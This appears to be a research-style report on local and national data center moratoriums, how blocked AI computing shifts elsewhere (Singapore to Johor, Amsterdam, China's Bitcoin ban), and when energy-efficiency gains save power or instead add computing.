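| Bernstein, June 2026 | Stranded capacity in the global pipeline | About 38 of 338 GW |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter of 2025 | Announced value of US projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | $98 billion |

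Most of the disagreement comes from what each group counts. SemiAnalysis counts projects that will open late because of a moratorium. Bernstein's total is global and, according to the blog, includes zoning fights and ballot measures. Bernstein's pipeline is also about nine times what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027, so it must contain many projects that are years from construction and some that nobody would have built anyway.

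Data Center Watch's $98 billion total is the sum of the projects' announced values, so a short delay to a large campus can add more to it than the cancellation of a small one. The total is also hard to convert to gigawatts. It is 3.3 GW if the announced values include chips, at $30 billion per gigawatt, and 11 GW if they cover only buildings and electrical equipment, at about $9 billion per gigawatt.

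SemiAnalysis's estimate is the most useful for computing in 2027 because it is tied to delivery dates. But the firm's figure for delayed capacity rose by half in a month, and the October figure leaves out the Texas permit pause, projects that counties rejected without a moratorium, and sites that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

Delays were common before most of the moratoriums existed. Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 data center projects due in 2025 were late, Axios reports. In February 2026, Sightline was tracking only nine canceled projects. Estimates of the delays caused by local opposition will therefore be too high if they include every late project in a hostile county.

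### Why the effects come late

A ban on new permits does little to data centers already under construction unless they still need a permit, such as an air permit for their generators. Barkin and colleagues calculate that builders have already started about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, that are at an advanced stage and should open that year. Most are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment in place outside. Companies have also signed almost $1 trillion of binding data center leases in 2026.

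SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028, most of which builders have not started. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues considered how much capacity planned for 2028 would be in states won by candidates who favored a pause. The total would be about 30 GW if those candidates won everywhere they ran, and 5.7 GW, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, if the less restrictive candidate won every race. Hinojosa's victory in Texas, which has about 18 GW planned for 2028, raises the lower figure to roughly 24 GW.

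Far less than 24 GW will probably be delayed, since many projects will get their permits before a pause begins or need them only after it ends. Even if a new Texas freeze pushed every site due there in 2028 into 2029, and companies built none of the missing capacity elsewhere, world compute at the end of 2028 would be about 13% lower than without the freeze, a delay of about eight weeks.

Any effect of a pause would appear in construction starts a year or two before it appeared in computing. If starts in 2027 fell in Texas, New York and Oregon but kept rising in similar states without a pause, the pauses would be the likely cause. A cluster of new projects just below 50 MW in New York would show that developers were avoiding the threshold. To learn whether total computing fell, researchers would also have to check whether projects had moved to other states or countries.

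If data center construction fell short of forecasts, that alone would be little evidence that a moratorium had worked. SemiAnalysis expects American additions to reach 84 GW in 2030, which would require far more power plants than the country now builds. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also think that memory and processors could become the main shortage in 2027 or 2028. If so, a moratorium could stop many data centers from being built without reducing computing.

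### Who has the authority

States control most land use decisions and delegate zoning to cities and counties, so local powers differ from state to state. Texas counties generally can't zone, so the legality of moratoriums such as the one Hill County adopted in May 2026 is uncertain. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that townships had no power to suspend development applications while they rewrote their zoning.

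Developers who sue over a moratorium in federal court face a difficult precedent. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Courts instead weigh how much an owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what the government was trying to do. A one-year pause backed by a genuine study should usually survive that test. Repeated extensions without new rules would be harder to defend.

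State law gives developers better arguments. In 2025 Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center, and the developer, Related Digital, sued under a state rule against excluding a land use for which there is a need. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. That case concerned a refusal rather than a moratorium, but any small government that pauses construction may have the same reason to settle when a multibillion-dollar company sues. Neighbors have also won in court, as in August 2025, when a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway project because the county had not given proper public notice. The developers later lost the project.

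States can stop more projects than counties can, because they issue air and water permits for every site within their borders. But the federal Clean Air Act gives permitting agencies one year to decide on a complete application to build a major source of pollution, so a longer freeze on those permits could lead to a lawsuit.

Congress could preempt, or override, state and local moratoriums under its power to regulate interstate commerce. It did something similar for cell towers in 1996, when it left zoning to local governments but barred them from prohibiting wireless service. The Constitution doesn't let Congress order state officials to process permits, but Congress can give the decision to a federal agency, as it did with interstate gas pipelines. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for legislation to preempt many state AI laws, but he excluded laws on data center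 infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The federal government can also offer its own land for data centers, since local zoning usually has little force there. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers.

### The national moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause. Their bill covers AI data centers with a peak load above 20 MW that use liquid cooling or high-performance server racks, as well as facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. These criteria are meant to separate AI from other computing, which a power threshold alone can't do. The pause would last until Congress passed a comprehensive law on AI safety and prosperity.

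The bill would slow AI far more than local pauses do. If it stopped all new American capacity for a year, at current growth rates the world would end that year with 44% less compute than otherwise, a delay of about seven months. If companies built half of the blocked capacity abroad, the delay would be about three months. The effect would take time to appear if the pause exempted sites already under construction, and a pause of several years would have a much larger effect.

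The bill is unlikely to pass. Brookings finds that it has little support in Congress, where members of both parties worry about losing ground to China. However, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium, and the Republican Nancy Mace supports one in South Carolina. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January. The new Democratic majority could reintroduce it, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

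### Pauses or oversight

The best argument for a pause is that a government has the most bargaining power before construction starts. A data center can stand for decades, and once it is running, officials can do little about its location or its demand for power. A year without approvals does little harm to a county that has no rules for noise, water or generators, and it gives officials time to write them. Developers have also become more generous as opposition has grown. Barkin and colleagues report that some now offer credits on household electricity bills, and that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept residents from learning about projects.

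Some people worried about AI safety support pauses on data center construction as a way to slow the training of advanced models. Local pauses are poorly suited to that purpose because they have delayed growth in the world's computing capacity by days at most, and they apply equally to sites that train advanced models and sites that store photos. Proposals to pause AI development itself are more direct.

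Brookings argues that slowing construction won't end the demand for computing, and that a pause accomplishes little unless officials use it to collect data and negotiate. It wants companies to disclose more about their projects, communities to sign agreements that guarantee them benefits, and states to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. It accepts moratoriums that give officials time for this work but warns that broad, long-lasting bans would harm the digital economy.

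Maine's experience supports part of this argument, because the state ended its tax incentives and created an advisory council without pausing construction. But its legislature acted while a moratorium was under serious debate, and companies or lawmakers might have conceded less without that threat. Oversight also requires staff and expertise that a small county may not have, while almost any county can stop issuing permits.

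Better oversight will not satisfy everyone. Iceotope describes local governments that rejected projects even after developers promised closed-loop cooling and noise limits. Brookings notes that some opponents fear losing their jobs to AI or distrust the power of large technology companies. Making a data center quieter and charging it for new power lines can't resolve those objections.

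## Where computing goes when one place refuses it

A company that loses a site to a construction ban or a grid limit may be able to replace it elsewhere, depending on what the computing is for and whether other places can offer power, land and permits. The best evidence on displacement comes from pauses on data centers in Singapore and Amsterdam, and from China's ban on Bitcoin mining.

### Which computing can move

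Signals take time to travel, so some services have to run fairly near their users. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a round trip through fiber takes 0.010 milliseconds per kilometer, then adds 20% because cables don't run straight, plus 5 milliseconds for processing. Under those assumptions, a service that must respond within 100 milliseconds can be up to 7,900 km from its users. A data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could serve Tokyo or Sydney within that limit, but not Virginia, which is about 15,500 km away and would need nearly 190 milliseconds for the round trip alone.

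| | Training run | Batch job, such as summarizing a million documents overnight | Live voice service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable delay | Days | Hours | A fraction of a second |
| Site it needs | One very large site, or a few linked ones | Any spare capacity | Capacity within reach of its users |
| What can tie it to a place | Power, chip licenses, security of the model | Privacy law, if the documents are personal | Distance and fiber links |

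Training can go almost anywhere because it is a long computation on fixed data with no user waiting for a reply (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*). Sending the data also takes little energy. At Qu and colleagues' figure of 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, moving a 40-terabyte collection of text takes 2.4 MWh, which a 1 GW site uses in nine seconds. A voice service is much harder to move because people in conversation usually reply within about a fifth of a second, and the AI needs some of that time to compute its answer.

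Laws can keep computing work in a country even when it could be done far away. Banks, hospitals and government agencies, for example, often have to store their data domestically. DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), a market report on Singapore and its neighbors, forecasts that regulated and delay-sensitive work will stay in Singapore while energy-intensive training shifts to nearby countries. Export controls also limit where companies may install advanced American chips. Poor fiber connections are a smaller obstacle. Qu and colleagues estimate that they add at most about $0.18 per watt ($180 million per gigawatt) to construction costs.

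This applies mainly to computing that companies have not yet installed. Once thousands of chips are running in a liquid-cooled building, a company can redirect the work in hours, but moving the equipment is slow and expensive.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when data centers used 7% of its electricity, and lifted the pause in January 2022. The pause did not stop every new project. DatacenterDynamics' *After the moratorium* describes one that two companies announced in June 2020, before the government had publicly acknowledged the pause. Since lifting the pause, the government has chosen projects selectively, and its first competition provisionally awarded only 80 MW to four winners.

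| Capacity in operation | Singapore | Johor |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 1,000 MW | 10 MW |
| Mid-2025 | About 1,000 MW | 487 MW |
| 2026 | 1,118 MW | 1,110 MW |

The 2021 figures come from *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, and JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025). The mid-2025 figures come from DC Byte. The 2026 figures come from the property consultancy Knight Frank and appear in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. Many articles, including Chandler's, say that Johor had already passed 1,500 MW in 2024, but w.media's *Johor* (2024) points out that this number includes data centers under construction and in early planning.

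Singapore was adding roughly 150 MW a year before the pause, according to a report cited in iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. At that rate it would have added 750 MW between 2021 and 2026. It added about 120 MW, a shortfall of some 630 MW, while Johor added 1,100 MW. So even if the whole shortfall went to Johor, more than 40% of Johor's growth had another cause.

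Chandler points to ChatGPT, which appeared ten months after Singapore lifted its pause and set off a worldwide search for computing sites. Malaysia was also unusually quick to connect sites to the grid. In 2023 its main electricity utility introduced a scheme to cut the time for a connection from more than three years to 12 months. According to TechNode Global, customers leased 260 MW in Johor in the first half of 2025, and social media companies accounted for 61% of demand. Some of those companies might once have chosen Singapore, but nobody has published a count.

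Displacement was slow at first. A pause of about three years blocked roughly 450 MW of capacity, and Johor did not reach that level until mid-2025, more than three years after the pause ended. Johor then more than doubled its capacity in about a year. One campus there, described in Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), now has 473 MW of power for computing equipment and 584,000 H100-equivalents, about two fifths as much compute as Colossus 2.

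Johor is now running into the problems that led Singapore to pause. Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) reports that the state has banned two types of data center that use extremely large amounts of water, and that residents have held the country's first protests against a data center. In November 2026 Johor's chief minister said the state had approved 21 million liters a day of treated water for data centers, out of 73 million requested (Free Malaysia Today, *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres*, 2026). Only 0.7% of Johor's capacity is vacant. A director at property firm Savills told reporters that interest in Thailand was already growing, so Johor's restrictions may now be displacing data centers in turn.

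### Amsterdam's one-year pause

On July 12, 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers, mainly because they were short of space. Projects already under way could continue, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019). The municipalities lifted the pause a year later and limited how much power the industry could add.

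Amsterdam was then Europe's largest data center hub, with 605 MW, ahead of London (559 MW), Frankfurt (315 MW) and Paris (183 MW), according to Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020). By 2023 it was adding less capacity than any of its main rivals. DatacenterDynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* reports 62 MW of new capacity there that year, compared with 82 MW in London, the next lowest. The Dutch Data Center Association says the pause caused international demand to drop sharply and move elsewhere in Europe, but it is an industry group with an interest in saying so, and it gives no figure for how much demand moved.

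The slowdown is smaller when measured against Amsterdam's own past growth. DatacenterDynamics' *Amsterdam resumes data center building after year's moratorium* reports that the sector had been growing by 10% to 15% a year, which would be 61 to 91 MW on a base of 605 MW. By that measure, 62 MW in 2023 was at the low end of normal. But Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam’s datacentres face challenges to retain high growth* reports a rate of 18.5% for the wider region, or 112 MW a year on the same base, which would make the drop much larger.

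The power limits were probably not the cause. They allow the two municipalities an average of 137 megavolt-amperes a year (roughly 137 MW of grid power), according to Data Centre Magazine's *Amsterdam's data centre industry resumes activity*. Grid congestion and a later national ban on most sites of 70 MW or more are more likely explanations. Reputation may have mattered too. A local operator told DatacenterDynamics that the two municipalities made up less than 20% of the Amsterdam market, but that foreign companies thought the whole city had closed. A short pause can therefore drive projects away from places it doesn't cover.

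### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by running specialized machines that make enormous numbers of guesses. The network's total computing power, or hashrate, is public, so researchers could watch what happened when China banned mining in June 2021.

| Date | World hashrate (exahashes per second) |
|---|---|
| May 2021, peak before the ban | 181 |
| June 27, 2021 | 57 |
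| December 21, 2021 | 194 |
| February 2022 | 248 |

The May figure is from Forkast and the others are from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The two sources use different data, and Forkast's series falls only to 85. Either way, at least half of the world's mining stopped within weeks, and the total recovered in about six months.

Much of the lost mining moved abroad. Between April and August 2021, the American share of world mining rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%, according to Rauchs, who worked on the Cambridge data. But some miners stayed in China. China's reported share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September, and was still 21% of the recovered world total in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers think many of these miners had never stopped and had been disguising their location.

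Kazakhstan soon had power cuts, raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. Its hashrate fell by 9% between October and January.

Bitcoin mining, like AI training, uses a great deal of electricity and doesn't need to be near users, but it is much easier to move. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can ship them in containers and plug them in at any warehouse with cheap power. AI chips need fast links to one another, and the newest also need liquid cooling. The Johor campus cost an estimated $17.9 billion. An AI developer may also need an export license and has customers who care where their data goes.

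Bitcoin also gives miners an incentive to replace lost capacity. The network pays out about the same number of coins each day however many machines are running, so the ban raised the earnings of every miner outside China. A shortage of AI computing raises rental prices too, but building a new data center takes much longer than plugging in a mining machine.

AI computing is in one respect easier to redirect than mining was. China's miners had to move equipment they were already using, while a ban on new data centers mostly affects chips that are still on order, which the buyer can have delivered to another country. Even so, displacement would probably take at least about six months for AI, and a year or two is more realistic.

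### Two models of where data centers could go

Qu and colleagues modeled what would happen in 2030 if companies built data centers where energy was plentiful and sent the computing there over fiber. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and combined them with maps of power lines, gas pipelines, fiber, water and land in 149 countries. They then used a computer program to find the locations that minimized total costs and the amount of capacity waiting for power. They repeated this for 36 combinations of data center growth and climate policy.

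The results depend on how much work can move. For servers with AI chips, the researchers assume that 25% of the work can go anywhere, 70% can go anywhere that keeps the delay under 100 milliseconds, and 5% has to stay local.

If companies only expanded local power supplies, 10% to 15% of the world's data center capacity would still be waiting for power in 2030. Moving the computing would bring more than 95% of that capacity online. In the low-growth scenario, 45% of the relocated capacity leaves the United States and 47% ends up in Canada. Relocation costs $9.60 per watt in construction, 46% less than the $17.70 for building power plants at the original sites. Adding $21 per watt for servers and chips to both reduces the saving to about 21%.

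These are projections, and the 95% figure is not a forecast of displacement. The program chooses sites as a single planner with a map of the whole world would, while real companies compete for sites and have to win over local residents. The model also puts no limit on fiber capacity and doesn't account for data security or, more importantly, politics. Tightening the delay limit to 50 milliseconds leaves only about 3% more of the delayed capacity without a connection, so the results don't depend much on that assumption.

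In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict where companies will build. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read company reports, policy documents and news from 2015 to 2025 and estimate where six large technology companies would expand. Places the documents described positively got higher probabilities. The researchers then projected electricity use to 2030 and divided it by each region's generating capacity to get a "Power Stress Index".

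The researchers project that North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific will have more than 90% of the six companies' AI computing capacity. Fewer than ten countries and American states account for nearly two thirds of the electricity demand. The researchers classify stress as high when their index exceeds 0.25. The index approaches 0.5 in Ireland, exceeds 0.25 in Oregon, and stays below 0.10 in Texas, Japan and Australia.

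This forecast is weaker evidence than the first model's cost estimates. Companies have reasons to sound optimistic about places they never build in, and the researchers chose the growth rates themselves. They assumed that new AI demand grows by 15% to 35% a year, while AI's power use has recently grown by at least 50%. The projected concentration is still plausible because it matches where companies have built so far.

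### Estimating displacement

To measure displacement, a researcher needs to know how much capacity the restriction blocked and how much extra capacity appeared elsewhere because of it. The blocked amount is what the place would have built without the restriction, estimated from its earlier growth or from similar unrestricted places, minus what it did build. The extra amount is growth elsewhere beyond what would have happened anyway.

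The Johor figures make it easy to overestimate displacement. Dividing all 1,100 MW of Johor's growth by Singapore's 630 MW shortfall gives 175%, which is impossible because displacement can't exceed the amount blocked. Displacement was 44% if only a quarter of Johor's growth was overflow from Singapore, and 87% if half was. A researcher could narrow this range by listing the companies that dropped plans in Singapore and checking where they built instead.

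The effect of blocking a site depends on how long the replacement takes as well as on the percentage replaced. Suppose a state blocks a 1 GW site, and companies build 70% of its capacity elsewhere a year later. Over five years, the 0.3 GW that is never built means a loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 gigawatt-years, and the one-year delay to the other 0.7 GW adds 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The total loss is 2.2 of the 5 gigawatt-years that the site would have supplied, or 44%.

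| Gigawatt-years lost over five years | 50% rebuilt | 70% rebuilt | 90% rebuilt | 100% rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year late | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Two years late | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The loss of computing can be smaller than the loss of power, but only if chips are plentiful. Chips bought a year later do about 40% more computing per watt, so the rebuilt 0.7 GW does nearly as much as the original 1 GW would have with older chips.

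Even without that gain, one site barely affects the world total. If AI capacity is about 50 GW, blocking a 1 GW site sets world compute back by about eight days. A year later, when 0.7 GW has been built elsewhere and the total has nearly doubled, the setback is about one day.

### Moving data centers on purpose

A policy can also aim to displace computing, for example to relieve a crowded grid. The Dutch government has tried to do this within its own borders by banning the largest data centers in most of the country but allowing them at a few northern sites. Malaysia's faster grid connections attract data centers without a ban.

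Moving can also cut emissions, depending on the destination. Qu and colleagues estimate that relocation would lower annual emissions from new data centers by 38%, from 185 to 115 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of the reduction comes from moving American capacity to Canada, which has much cleaner electricity. Moving European capacity to North Africa would raise emissions by 17 million tonnes. The Cambridge researchers cite a study suggesting that China's mining ban may also have worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. A climate policy that pushes data centers out therefore needs some influence over where they go.

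Location matters for AI safety because it affects which government can inspect a data center, demand its records or order it to stop. A country whose strict rules drive away training may lose its best means of enforcing them. It keeps some power over its own companies abroad, and the United States can attach conditions to chip licenses, but both kinds of control are harder to enforce than an inspection at home. The concern is greatest in the Gulf monarchies, where courts, journalists and voters have less power to challenge a project that the rulers support. In Qu and colleagues' high-growth scenario, the Middle East receives more than 40% of the capacity that leaves European countries.

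Data centers in the Gulf also face military risks. The United Arab Emirates is revising its plan for a 5 GW AI campus after the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new design replaces a single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States made Gulf data centers targets by also using them for its military.

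The war has not ended the region's appeal. Speakers at a June forum said that major companies would not abandon their Gulf investments (Combs 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). The September redesign partly supports them, since the UAE is changing the project rather than canceling it. A long conflict would still make the UAE less attractive, as it does in the Carnegie study's country ranking.

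### Are some places hard to replace?

High displacement in the past may not predict what would happen if a place as large as Texas restricted computing. Singapore's shortfall was about 630 MW over five years. Texas has about 18 GW planned for 2028 alone, 16 times the capacity now operating in Johor. Few places can add that much power in a year, and those that can are already using it for their own projects.

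Alternative sites are also becoming scarcer. Denmark's grid operator has paused all new requests for large connections, with 14 GW of data centers already waiting, twice the country's peak demand (Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard ’round the world*). Dublin has had its own limits since 2021. In Qu and colleagues' model, good sites also run short when demand grows quickly, which reduces Canada's share of relocated capacity from 47% to 29%.

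On the other hand, companies can expand sites they already have. Tech Brew reports that Meta raised the planned capacity of its Louisiana campus from 2 to 5 GW. The added 3 GW is nearly three times Johor's operating capacity, and it required no new site. If one American state banned construction, much of the blocked capacity would probably move to other states within a few years. If Texas and several other large states restricted construction at the same time, companies would compete for the same few alternatives, and a larger share of the blocked capacity would be built late or never.

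## Energy efficiency: when it saves power and when it adds computing

A company that can't find a new site can still get more computing out of the electricity it already has. Efficiency rules appeal to governments as a way to get the same computing with less power. Better efficiency does save electricity when a shortage of chips is what limits computing, but if electricity is the limit, companies use the saved power to run more chips, so an efficiency rule can speed up AI.

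### Buildings, chips and software

Efficiency gains can come from buildings with a lower PUE, from chips that do more computing per watt, or from software that needs fewer calculations for each answer.

Data center buildings have the least room left for efficiency gains. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators every year, found an average PUE of 2.5 in 2007 and 1.56 in 2024, with almost no improvement since 2018. Large data centers do much better, at about 1.1 to 1.2, according to *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026). At a PUE of 1.1, only 9% of the electricity goes to overhead.

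PUE is also a flawed target because it can rise when a site cuts its power use. Suppose a site's servers draw 100 MW and its overhead draws 20 MW, for a PUE of 1.2. The operator then installs servers that do the same work with 80 MW, and the overhead falls to 18 MW. The site now uses 98 MW instead of 120 MW, but its PUE has risen to 1.225, so it would break a limit of 1.2.

The energy efficiency of leading chips is improving much faster, by 40% a year according to Epoch AI. Google, as cited by Gujral and colleagues, says it gets over six times as much computing from a unit of electricity as it did five years earlier, an improvement of about 43% a year. A single chip generation can bring a large gain. Google's TPU v4 was 2.7 times as energy-efficient as the TPU v3, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026).

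Several techniques make AI software more efficient. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely. *Position* (2026), a paper on open-source AI, says that using 8 bits per number can cut the memory a model needs to about a quarter. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept about 97% of the larger model's abilities. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parts for each question. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) attributes a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese models to this design rather than to cheaper inputs in China.

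There is no standard unit for the computing used to produce an answer, so prices are the usual evidence for software gains. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that a million input tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model at least as good, in early 2026. That is a 600-fold drop, or about threefold a year. Software accounts for only part of that drop, because chips also improved and providers began a price war in 2024.

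### The rebound condition

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power led factories to use much more of it. Economists call this increase in use rebound, and when it exceeds the original saving, they call it backfire or the Jevons paradox. Rebound usually cancels only part of the saving. In a simulation cited in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025), a 5% improvement in energy efficiency in every sector of an economy cut energy use by 3.5% in the short run and 2.5% in the long run. Rebound therefore cancelled 30% of the saving at first and 50% later.

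For AI, the size of the rebound depends on how much an efficiency gain lowers the cost of computing and how strongly demand responds. Let *Q* be the amount of computing people buy and *η* the computing done per unit of electricity, so that energy use is *Q*/*η*. A 1% rise in *η* then does two things:

1. Each unit of computing needs 1% less electricity.
2. If electricity is a share *s* of the cost of computing, that cost falls by *s*%. With a price elasticity of *ε* (in absolute value), people buy *εs*% more computing.

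Adding the two gives:

**change in energy use = (*εs* − 1)%**

Rebound cancels a share *εs* of the saving, and energy use rises only if *εs* is greater than 1.

Electricity is about 7% to 8% of the yearly cost of an AI site. If electricity's share of cost (*s*) is 0.07 and the price elasticity of demand for computing (*ε*) is 1.5, a 1% efficiency gain from better cooling lowers energy use by 0.895%. The gain would raise total energy use, an outcome called backfire, only if the elasticity were above 14, which is far higher than any estimate for computing.

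A better chip does more computing per watt and usually more per dollar. If the whole cost of computing falls in proportion to the gain in efficiency, *s* is effectively 1. With *ε* = 1.5, a 1% gain then raises energy use by 0.5%. New chips tend to cost more than the ones they replace, so the effective value of *s* is probably somewhat below 1. More efficient software has much the same effect, since an answer that takes half as many calculations needs half the hardware and half the electricity.

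| Change in energy use after a 1% efficiency gain | *s* = 0.07 (cooling) | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 (chips and software, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.5 | −0.97% | −0.75% | −0.5% |
| *ε* = 1 | −0.93% | −0.5% | 0 |
| *ε* = 1.5 | −0.90% | −0.25% | +0.5% |
| *ε* = 2.5 | −0.83% | +0.25% | +1.5% |

The same logic applies to a proposal by some cryptographers that Bitcoin miners do useful calculations, such as those in AI models, instead of their usual guessing. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) shows that this could raise total electricity use, because the mining reward would act as a subsidy, making useful computing cheaper and increasing demand for it. In the paper's example, useful computing initially consumes 1 unit of electricity and mining 0.25. With an elasticity of 3, total use rises from 1.25 to 1.5 units after the switch. With an elasticity of 1, the paper's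 formula gives a fall to 1.21 units, a saving of only 3%.

### How strongly demand responds

Nobody has measured *ε* for AI computing as a whole. The nearest estimates are for ordinary cloud computing. Hull and Sattath list 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud in 2013, between 0.63 and 0.94 for most types of rented server in a recent study, and about 0.5 in another.

For language models, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run price elasticities just above 1. Because they compare companies that sell the same open model at different prices, part of this response is customers switching sellers, so total demand must respond less. They conclude that a Jevons paradox has limited scope, at least in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, also finds that overall demand responds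 weakly to price. It finds some evidence of the paradox among very cheap models, which people began using for many more tasks.

Spending figures seem to suggest the opposite. The consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450%, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. Companies therefore bought 5.5 times as many tokens and spent 2.75 times as much on them. If price were the only cause, *ε* would be about 2.5. But models also became more capable that year, and AI agents began to use far more tokens per request. Both changes would have raised use even at constant prices.

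A similar calculation suggests that efficiency is not the main reason AI uses more power each year. With *ε* = 1.5 and *s* = 1, a 40% gain in performance per watt raises energy use by 18%. AI's power capacity probably grew by about 90% in the past year. Better chips alone would explain that growth only if *ε* were 2.9. Better models, new users and investors' expectations more likely caused most of it.

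*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for computing has lost its natural limit. A person can watch only so much video in a day, but a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, can keep improving its answer with more computing. That makes a strong rebound more plausible. But budgets still limit what customers use. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its yearly AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. A customer who spends a fixed amount has an elasticity of 1, so a more efficient chip leaves that customer's energy use unchanged.

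Long-run models depend heavily on assumptions about economic growth. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) added AI computing to a model of the American economy and energy system. With no efficiency gains, it projected that AI data centers would use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. Varying the price elasticity between 0.2 and 1.2 changed electricity demand by at most 5%, while assuming that AI use grows faster as incomes rise increased demand by about 150% by mid-century.

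Kim and colleagues also ran their model with performance per watt doubling every 2.34 years, or growing 34% a year. AI's electricity use in the model then fell so low that they called the result implausible. Leading chips have improved faster than that, yet AI's electricity use has kept rising. The model therefore seems to underestimate how quickly demand for AI is growing now, though it may still be useful for studying the 2040s.

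### When power is scarce

The rebound formula assumes that companies can get as many chips and as much power as they are willing to pay for. When chips or power run out, the shortage determines how energy use changes, whatever the elasticity.

If a 100 MW site lowers its PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 and still draws 100 MW, the power reaching its computing equipment rises from 66.7 MW to 83.3 MW, an increase of 25%.

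| What limits the site | Computing | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Rises by 25% | Stays at 100 MW |
| Chips | Unchanged | Falls to 80 MW |
| Demand, with *ε* = 1 and *s* = 0.07 | Rises by about 1.4% | Falls to about 81 MW |

When power is scarce, rebound is 100%. Even if the owner has no chips for the extra 16.7 MW, the savings may not last, because the utility can give the unused supply to the next data center in the queue. An efficiency mandate therefore makes room for more computing in a region with a full grid. This suits a government that wants more AI without more power plants, but works against anyone hoping an electricity shortage will slow AI down.

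The effect of PUE on total growth is small, however. If every AI data center in the world had a PUE of 1.3 and lowered it to 1.2, the same power would support 8% more computing. At current growth rates, the world would reach any later level a little over four weeks sooner. Chips matter far more, so a rule that pushed owners to scrap old ones early could speed up AI considerably where power is the limit, provided that new chips were available. (Denying efficient chips to a rival has the opposite effect.)

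### Rules in Germany, the EU, China and Singapore

Germany has one of the strictest laws. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Act, a data center that opens after June 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2 or lower within two years of opening. Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. New sites must also pass on some of their waste heat, for example to a district heating network. The required share rises to 20% for sites opening from July 2028.

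In August 2026 the government published its first register of data centers. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026), a guest article critical of the government, reports that only 319 of an estimated 2,000 sites disclosed their data by name, and another 166 did so anonymously. About a third of the sites already met the future PUE limits, and another third had a PUE above 1.5. Operators with good figures have more reason to publish them, so the share of all sites that comply is probably lower. Sites reused just under 3% of their energy as heat.

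The heat rule may affect construction more than the PUE limit does, because a large AI company already knows how to build a site with a PUE of 1.2 but needs a nearby customer for its waste heat.

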